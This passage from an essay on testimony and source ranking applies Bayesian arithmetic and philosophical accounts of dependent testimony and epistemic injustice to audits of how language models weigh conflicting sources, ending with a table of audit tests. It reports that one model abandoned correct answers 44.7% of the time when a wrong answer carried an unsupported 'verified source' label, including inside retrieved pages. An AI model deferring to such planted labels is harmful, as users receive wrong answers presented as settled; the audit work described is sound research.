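For the stronger source this is 0.9/0.1, or 9. For a weaker source's report of 4 p.m., the corresponding ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. When reports are independent, their ratios multiply. With n independent weaker sources on the other side, the odds in favour of noon are

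odds = 9 / 2.33ⁿ

and the probability of noon is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Sources saying 4 p.m. | Their combined ratio | Probability that noon is right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.33 | 0.79 |
| Two, independent | 5.44 | 0.62 |
| Three, independent | 12.70 | 0.41 |
| One, plus any number of exact copies | 2.33 | 0.79 |

Three independent sources of the weaker kind outweigh the stronger one, but a thousand copies of a single weak source do not. The number needed also depends on how weak the sources are. If each were right only 60% of the time, its ratio would be 1.5, and it would take six to outweigh the stronger source. Always believing the highest-ranked source is therefore wrong in some cases, and so is always believing the majority. Applying a ranking correctly requires knowing roughly how much the sources differ in reliability and how they are connected.

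Some philosophers would object to adding up the evidence like this when one source is an authority. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's testimony replaces a person's other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. On that view, once a real authority has said noon, the other reports no longer count. Lackey objects that this view could justify believing an otherwise reliable pastor who says that women are inherently inferior to men, because the listener would have to set aside every reason to think otherwise. Philosophers who side with Lackey treat an authority's word as a very strong reason that other evidence can still outweigh, which is how it enters the calculation.

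### Whether a repeater adds anything

Goldman gives two examples in which counting heads goes wrong. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. A rumour gains nothing when a second, third and fourth person repeat it uncritically. To put this formally, let X and Y be two people who both assert a claim H. The strength of their combined testimony is

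[P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X does, H true) / P(Y asserts H | X does, H false)]

The first factor is the likelihood ratio for X alone. If Y is a blind follower, Y is certain to agree with X whether H is true or false, so the second factor is 1/1 and Y adds nothing. The same happens if Y follows X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when it is false.

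Y can meet this condition without being isolated from X. A scientist may learn of a claim from a colleague and accept it after checking the argument and finding no flaws, but might have rejected the claim had it been wrong. Goldman thinks novices can often presume some independence of this kind among scientists, who are expected to criticise each other's work.

When experts split more evenly, Goldman warns against just following the larger group, since the smaller one may be more reliable or its members more independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested assuming independence unless there is evidence against it. Goldman rejects this because people in the same field often learn from the same third person. Someone who ranks sources should likewise be slow to assume that two newspapers with the same story have each confirmed it.

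David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and gives a qualified defence of counting how many experts hold a view. (This is not the C. A. J. Coady who defended default trust.) If people repeat only the rumours they find plausible, and have some ability to spot false ones, a rumour repeated by many people has been through many small checks. David Coady's earlier article, *Rumour Has It*, calls the usual arguments against believing rumours extremely weak.

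Lackey also defends the value of a discerning repeater in a 2013 chapter, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses at length. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he checks the answer before accepting it, his agreement makes it more likely to be right. Even if he checks only whether Beth is generally good at logic, his decision to copy her is some evidence that she is. Lackey calls an opinion like Chad's dependent but *autonomous*, because he used his own judgement in relying on Beth.

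The size of the effect depends on how many errors the repeater catches. Suppose one of the 70% sources says 4 p.m., and a second person repeats it after a check that always passes a correct time and catches half of the wrong ones. The second person is twice as likely to repeat a true claim as a false one, a ratio of 2. Together, the two have a ratio of 4.67, which lowers the probability that the stronger source is right about noon from 0.79 to 0.66. An independent second source would have lowered it to 0.62, so a careful repeater can provide nearly as much evidence as a new witness.

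Barnett accepts Lackey's judgement about Chad, the careful copier, but defends the principle that a completely dependent opinion adds nothing. One person's opinion is completely dependent on another's if someone who knew how both people work, and what the first would say, could have been certain in advance what the second would say. Chad's agreement therefore counts if his double-checking sometimes finds mistakes, but adds nothing if he never changes an answer, because his agreement was then certain from the start.

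More people agreeing can add no evidence even when nobody has copied anyone else. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chick by its walk, using a rule that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Even if they learned the rule separately and never met, once one of them calls a chick male, the rest are certain to agree, so the probability that the chick is male stays at 90%.

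Unpredictability is not enough to give an opinion value, though. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six on a die, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure what he will write, and he is right more often than not if Beth is reliable, but anyone who already knows Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six.

Many sources are only partly dependent on each other. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe two experts who separately read the same new book and come to believe its conclusion. Both rely on the book, but each uses their own expertise to judge it, so a novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears from only one of them.

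These distinctions narrow the disagreement considerably. Under Goldman's formula, a repeater already counts as further evidence if they are more likely to pass on true claims than false ones, so much of the dispute is about how common such repeaters are and how easily a hearer can recognise them. For example, a local blogger who read the forum post about the recycling centre and phoned the centre before repeating it adds some evidence, while a website that automatically copies the post adds none.

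### Credibility lowered by prejudice

These theories all concern whether the hearer is right to believe the speaker. Miranda Fricker, a different philosopher from Elizabeth Fricker, considers how a bad judgement harms the speaker. Her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* introduced *testimonial injustice*, which occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. A central example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite strong evidence that he is innocent.

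Doubting an honest speaker is an injustice, rather than an ordinary mistake, when the doubt comes from prejudice. Someone who doubts an honest witness because of a convincing forged document has misjudged the witness but followed the evidence. It is also not unjust to give a speaker little credibility when there are good grounds for it, as when a blindfolded man describes passing cars.

A hearer can commit this injustice while seeming to follow any of the theories. Elizabeth Fricker allows people to rely on impressions of a speaker that they can't fully explain, such as not liking the look of someone, and a prejudice can easily feel like such an impression. Under default trust, a hearer may treat an accent or a name as a defeater even though it isn't evidence of unreliability. Credentials carry a similar risk, because if a profession long excluded some groups, people in those groups will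 have fewer credentials than their knowledge merits. Ranking sources by credentials will then preserve the effects of that exclusion even if the person using the ranking isn't prejudiced.

A ranking avoids testimonial injustice only if any low position is based on evidence about the source's accuracy, competence or motive. For example, tenants in a public housing block may be the best witnesses to whether the heating worked last week, whatever the landlord's official log records. Ranking them below the log because they "always complain" would require evidence that their past complaints were false. Trusting the landlord without evidence could do the same harm, even if nobody thought badly of the tenants, because moving one source up a ranking moves another down.

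## Whether the measured rankings are defensible

The simplest way to judge a model's ranking of sources is to ask whether a person who used the same ranking would be entitled to the resulting beliefs. Some of the patterns that audits have found pass this test, and others clearly fail it. Whether a model or its user can be entitled to beliefs in this way is a separate question.

Schuster and colleagues describe how models rank sources but do not recommend a ranking. In their ethics statement they write that "there exists no perfect, context-free source hierarchy" for developers to aim at.

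### Institutions above individuals

Eleven of the 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested ranked both government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. This ranking is easy to defend within the test. Each kind of subject was given a suitable agency. For example, a civil registry supplied the facts about people. A registry exists to record dates of birth, while the prompt gave no reason to think that a random user knew the person. The registry's job is therefore the only available reason to prefer one claim, and it favors the registry's, so reductionists and non-reductionists could both accept the preference.

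The same design limits what the result can justify. It did not include comparisons between an agency and someone better placed to know, such as a passenger on a platform who contradicts the rail operator's timetable. A model that preferred the operator in that case would be ranking sources by type rather than by competence on the question.

The size of the preference matters as well as its direction. If agencies were right 90% of the time and users 70%, a reader with no other evidence should give the agency's claim a probability of 0.79 when the two contradict each other. A model that gave it 0.99 would rank the sources correctly but defer too much to the agency.

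### The dispute over deferring to institutions

Schuster and colleagues hold that trust in institutions is generally good. The best argument for this is that institutions have procedures for correcting errors. A council that publishes the wrong closing time gets complaints, and it has someone whose job is to fix the page. A newspaper can print a correction, and people it has wronged can sue, whereas an anonymous user can abandon the account. These procedures help explain why an institution would be right, and Elizabeth Fricker prefers such explanations to a track record alone.

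The argument holds only where an institution's procedures work. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that outside interests can lobby and capture institutions. A regulator that depends on the industry it supervises might play down a danger but still keep accurate records of licences, so its dependence is a reason to trust it less about the danger but not about the licences.

Censorship is a more serious problem because it also removes the sources that would expose an error. If one ministry decides what ten newspapers may print, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a statement from the ministry itself. Carragher found that questions in Russian drew 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state-controlled media as questions in English, which suggests that a general preference for institutions could serve some users much worse than others.

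Schuster and colleagues also warn that institutions tend to reproduce society's inequalities, so marginalised people's accounts can be more credible than the official view. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan. After the city switched its water supply to the polluted Flint River, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. Officials repeatedly dismissed these complaints until academic researchers found high levels of lead.

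A model that always put the city's statements first would have repeated the officials' mistake. But the case doesn't show that residents should outrank institutions in general. The residents needed no expertise to report that their water was brown, and their reports were a reason to doubt the city's assurances. But they could not see or smell lead, and researchers from another kind of institution had to measure it.

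Kay and colleagues call one form of this harm *amplified testimonial injustice*. A model picks up prejudices from its training text and repeats them to a huge audience, many of whom regard its answers as objective. Kay and colleagues argue that this happens only when people give the algorithm too much credibility, and so believe its answer over the people it describes.

Source audits have found little direct evidence of this kind of prejudice. Personal details had only weak effects in Schuster and colleagues' tests, but those tests did not vary race or class. A model could also discount a group indirectly. If the group's members mostly speak as individuals while officials speak for institutions, a model that ranks institutions first will discount the group without responding to anyone's identity.

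*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) extends the charge to language, arguing that a model that processes Swahili less well than English effectively treats Swahili speakers' testimony as less reliable. This stretches the concept, because misunderstanding a message is different from judging it unreliable. Unequal access to information, another of Kay and colleagues' categories, fits the harm better.

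A developer who wants a model to trust only good institutions faces a circular problem, which *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* describes for misinformation. Someone can't know that a selection process is reliable without knowing that the items it selects really are misinformation, and they can't know that without knowing that the process is reliable. Breaking the circle requires independent evidence about either the process or the items, such as a visit to the recycling centre at closing time. Deference is therefore easiest to defend on routine records that outsiders can check, and hardest when an institution reports on its own conduct, as Flint's officials did.

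### Popularity, prestige and subject

All 13 models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. When a source has a large audience, more people can notice its mistakes, and a well-known newspaper has more to lose by making them. But people also follow accounts because they are entertaining or already popular. By Goldman's standard, popularity is evidence only if accurate sources attract larger audiences than inaccurate ones. An auditor could test this for newspapers by comparing circulation with factual ratings. A follower count is a very weak reason to believe a user about something like how many people a hall can seat, since it doesn't suggest that the user has ever been there.

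Favouring academic prestige is easier to justify, because a journal's name reflects its reviewers' judgement, which is useful when a reader can't tell whether a trial was run properly. In Jinadu and colleagues' experiment, credentials accounted for most of the advantage of prestigious papers. The models could judge relevance from the titles and abstracts, so prestige should not have affected that part of the choice. It could reasonably have affected the rest, since an abstract gives little evidence of whether the methods were sound. But favouring prestige puts good work from less famous venues at a disadvantage. That disadvantage can grow over time, because papers that models recommend may gain citations and so look more prestigious later.

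Preferences that vary by subject have the best support. The models that Khan and colleagues tested favoured the *New England Journal of Medicine* on health but not on computer vision. Elizabeth Fricker's account requires this variation, because competence on one subject doesn't carry over to another. The oddly high rank of the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* for papers about language calls for some caution, since rankings based on competence would probably not place it there.

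### Repetition, track records and "verified" labels

Showing the models one user's table twice moved their answers by 30 points, enough to outweigh a government agency. Because the prompt attributed both copies to the same user, every theory treats the second as adding no evidence, including theories that give weight to repetition by people who can tell true claims from false ones. Responding to repetition could still be a useful habit on average on the open web, where people have sometimes checked a claim before repeating it.

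The models may also have given too little weight to real agreement. Naming two users above a single table moved the answers by only about 6 points. That might be reasonable if the two had made one joint observation, but two users who made separate observations should count for more than one user quoted twice.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can have, yet Qwen3.8-27B identified the better of two records 99.5% of the time without ever letting it affect a choice. The main excuse is that eight past reports make a small sample. Suppose that a reader starts with no idea how accurate Ann and Ben are, and that Ann has been right seven times out of eight and Ben four. Laplace's rule of succession estimates each person's accuracy as

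accuracy = (correct reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

which gives 0.8 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. If they now name different cabinets and their errors are independent, the odds that Ann is right are (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5), or 4 to 1. Even this short record should decide the matter unless something else favours Ben. GPT-6 Sol's choices, which followed the better record every time, are therefore much easier to defend than Qwen's.

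A source's good record can still be a poor guide to a particular report. Zhang and colleagues weakened some reports by hiding part of the item's identifier, so a report might have been about a different binder. This changed choices by only 0.8 to 15.1 points in the 12 models with usable results, and by 4.8 points in GPT-6 Sol. Elizabeth Fricker's definition of competence covers the particular occasion, so a doubtful identification should reduce trust even in Ann. The small effects don't prove that the models ignored this doubt, because an excellent record can outweigh some doubt about which item a report describes.

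The label "verified source" flipped 44.7% of GPT-5.4's correct answers in Kumar and Chopra's trivia test. This deference is hard to defend, because GPT-5.4 usually knew the right answer, which is a strong defeater, and the note included no named source whose reliability anyone could check. In the model's defence, the note is testimony, which a non-reductionist may accept by default, and a developer might have good reasons for it that the model can't see. That defence is even weaker when the label appears inside a retrieved page, because the label is then the page's own claim about itself. Gemini-3.1-Pro almost never followed the note, so this failure is avoidable.

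### The scarcity of right-leaning outlets

Right-leaning sites received at most 1.2% of any company's scored news citations in Yang's data. The left and right may not publish equal amounts of accurate reporting, so equal shares would be the wrong standard. The scarcity could result from quality, supply, bias or a combination of these.

If outlets on one political side are scarce because of their lower quality, the scarcity is defensible. It should then disappear when an auditor compares left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same factual rating.

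If the cause is supply, the search engine returns few right-leaning pages, perhaps because their publishers block crawlers. The model should then cite the right-leaning pages it does receive at the same rate as left-leaning pages with similar content and position in the results. The model's ranking would not be at fault, although users would still see a narrow selection.

If the cause is bias, the model should treat the same article as less credible under a right-leaning outlet's name than under another outlet's, even when the two outlets have similar factual ratings and are equally well known. That would penalize the right-leaning outlet without any evidence of inaccuracy, which none of the theories allows.

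Models tend to call reliable right-leaning sites unreliable, which is some evidence of bias. All three models tested in *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) showed this tendency across repeated random samples of 40 news sites for each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard verdict.

However, the comparison matched sites only by category. If "reliable" covers every score from 60 to 100, the right-leaning sites could have scored lower than the others. GPT-4o mini also called 75% of sites with a medium credibility rating from Media Bias/Fact Check unreliable. A model that rates middling sites this low would produce the same gap if more of the reliable right-leaning sites were middling. These models are also old, and they judged homepages instead of choosing what to cite. The evidence so far justifies a matched test, but it doesn't show how much of the scarcity is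 due to bias.

### Whether a model can receive or give testimony

A person who believes the council's timetable receives testimony from the council. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) denies that a model trained on text receives testimony, since the model is neither a normal hearer nor a speaker who takes responsibility. It says the model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". On this view, the training text supports what a model produces only if corrections survive data selection and training. The paper predicts that source identities and defeaters (reasons to give up a claim) will survive less consistently than general patterns of language. For example, a model might retain a newspaper's claim but lose the later retraction.

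The more common question is whether a model can give testimony. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that it can't. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action that makes the speaker responsible for defending the claim. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire but doesn't try to leave hasn't really asserted it, because the child doesn't understand what follows from the claim. Sparrow and Flenady argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. They conclude that a machine can't assert anything, and that its output gives people a reason to believe something only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, makes a similar point about reputation, which human speakers risk when they publish a claim.

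*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two conditions for making assertions. The speaker's output must have the function of describing the world, and the speaker must be open to sanction by the people it deals with. Butlin and Viebahn think that training a model for correctness may satisfy the first condition but not the second. A user can press a thumbs-down button or cancel a subscription, but that mainly affects the company. They also discuss *proxy assertions*, which an AI system generates on a person's behalf. If the council put a chatbot on its own website to give opening hours, the chatbot's answers might count as the council's assertions. A general-purpose chatbot that picks the newspaper's time over the council's is not answering on anyone's behalf in this way.

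People could learn from this output even if it isn't testimony. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) cites Elizabeth Fricker's example of automated announcements at a railway station. Fricker calls them "fake testimony", but accepts that a passenger who finds out they are automated still has a good basis for believing them. Sparrow and Flenady could agree, because the railway company stands behind its announcements. The disagreement is about a reliable system that nobody stands behind. A reliabilist, who holds that a reliable process is what justifies a belief, would say that its users can have justified beliefs. Sparrow and Flenady would say that its output alone gives them no reason to believe anything.

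In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio argues that people can learn from systems that have no beliefs. Baggio rejects the principle that a hearer can know something purely on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it too. Lackey had already given a counterexample, a teacher who teaches evolution without believing it. Baggio adds HealthBot-X, an imaginary medical system that suggests a rare neurological disorder to doctors who had missed it. Baggio argues that the two cases have the same structure, and that what matters is whether the source does its job within a system of reliable practices.

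The medical case is less convincing than the classroom one, because the system recommends an antibody test and the doctors then confirm the diagnosis, so their knowledge may rest on the test. Baggio replies that we would credit a human who had made the same suggestion. That shows that the system contributed, but not that its word alone was enough.

Baggio also describes a weaker principle, which requires only that the first source in a chain of testimony has knowledge. A chatbot that passes on the council's correct timetable could satisfy this, since somebody at the council knows the hours. But the principle doesn't cover the chatbot's choice between three conflicting times. Somebody may have vouched for each report without anyone who knows about the recycling centre having judged which to believe. The ranking is therefore the part of the answer that most needs independent support.

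Some philosophers avoid the dispute by changing the categories. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, criticises treating beliefs from chatbots as "instrument-based", like those from a thermometer, and proposes a new classification. Freiman suggests the term *AI-testimony* for output that states a proposition, reaches the user without another human's direct involvement, and seems to the user like a human's statement. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were testifiers without claiming that they are. This fits ordinary behaviour. As *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out, people argue with chatbots and cite them, and companies design them to apologise and correct themselves. An auditor can adopt the same approach, since a test of how a model ranks sources doesn't depend on whether its answers are really assertions.

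### Whether a user inherits warrant from a hidden ranking

If a chatbot ranks sources very well but its users can't see the ranking, a simple reliabilist would say that their beliefs are still justified. Miller and Record (2013), in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, disagree, on grounds they developed for personalised search engines. They cite the activist Eli Pariser, who asked two friends to search for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One saw news and the other investment information. Each might have had good evidence for what she came to believe, but neither knew what the filter had left out.

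Miller and Record conclude that beliefs formed this way are less justified than they would be if the person knew how the filter worked or also used other sources. In their view, people are responsible only for checks they can practicably make, and the standard depends on the stakes and on the person's role. Someone planning a trip to the recycling centre could open the links or phone the council. Most users couldn't reconstruct a model's ranking, so they can't be at fault for not doing so.

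Past experience with a chatbot gives users some reason to trust its answers, but it can mislead them when sources conflict, which is when the ranking matters. In an invented example, the sources agree on 90% of questions, and the chatbot answers 98% of those correctly. The sources conflict on the other 10%, and it answers 60% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60%, or 94.2%. A user who knows only this figure will be far too confident in the chatbot's answers when the sources conflict. The chatbot could prevent this by mentioning the conflict, even without explaining its ranking.

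Smooth, confident answers make the problem worse. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, argue that users can't easily match their trust to a model's trustworthiness when its data and workings are hidden and it converses fluently. Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, describes a student who looks up a health condition and gets a summary with no visible author or source. She can't judge it by credentials, interests or track record because she doesn't know who it came from.

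A user's experience with a chatbot can also go out of date without warning. Lawfare points out that one unannounced product decision can sharply reduce Reddit's role in the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive. A user who had checked the chatbot carefully a month earlier would have no reason to check again.

Secrecy harms the sources too. Kay and colleagues describe a prisoner who was wrongly denied parole because of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, and who stayed in prison even after giving human supervisors evidence of the mistake. Tenants or local bloggers whom a chatbot ranks low face a similar but milder problem, because they can't challenge a judgement they don't know about.

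### Turning the requirements into tests

An auditor can test each of these requirements by changing one thing at a time. The auditor needs to set the pass mark before the test, for example that the answer changes in at least 90% of matched pairs. A pass under one wording is weak evidence, so the audit can repeat each test with new wordings and new subjects. It can then report how widely each pass holds, using the categories in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), which separates recommendations with no support in the situation at hand from those whose support holds in some versions of it, in all of them, or beyond it.

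| Requirement | Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence on the subject | Ask for the official hours, then whether the gates were open last Saturday | The model favours the council on the first and the eyewitness on the second | It favours the same source on both |
| Reasons from outside the source | Add "verified" to a wrong answer, with no evidence | The correct answer stays the same | The model adopts the wrong one |
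| Sensitivity to defeaters | Reveal that the preferred page is three years old | Preference for that page falls | Nothing changes |
| Use of track records | Swap two sources' records | The choice follows the better record | The choice stays with the same source |
| Evidence independence | Add an exact copy of a report, then a separate observation | Only the separate observation adds support | The copy adds support, or the observation adds none |
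| No prejudice | Swap names that suggest a different group or political side, with equal factual records | No consistent difference | One group or side regularly loses |
| Actual reliability | Compare the ranking with each source's accuracy on checkable questions | Higher-ranked sources are more accurate | The order is unrelated or reversed |
| A user who can judge | Ask a question on which good sources conflict | The answer reports the conflict and who said what | It gives one version as settled |
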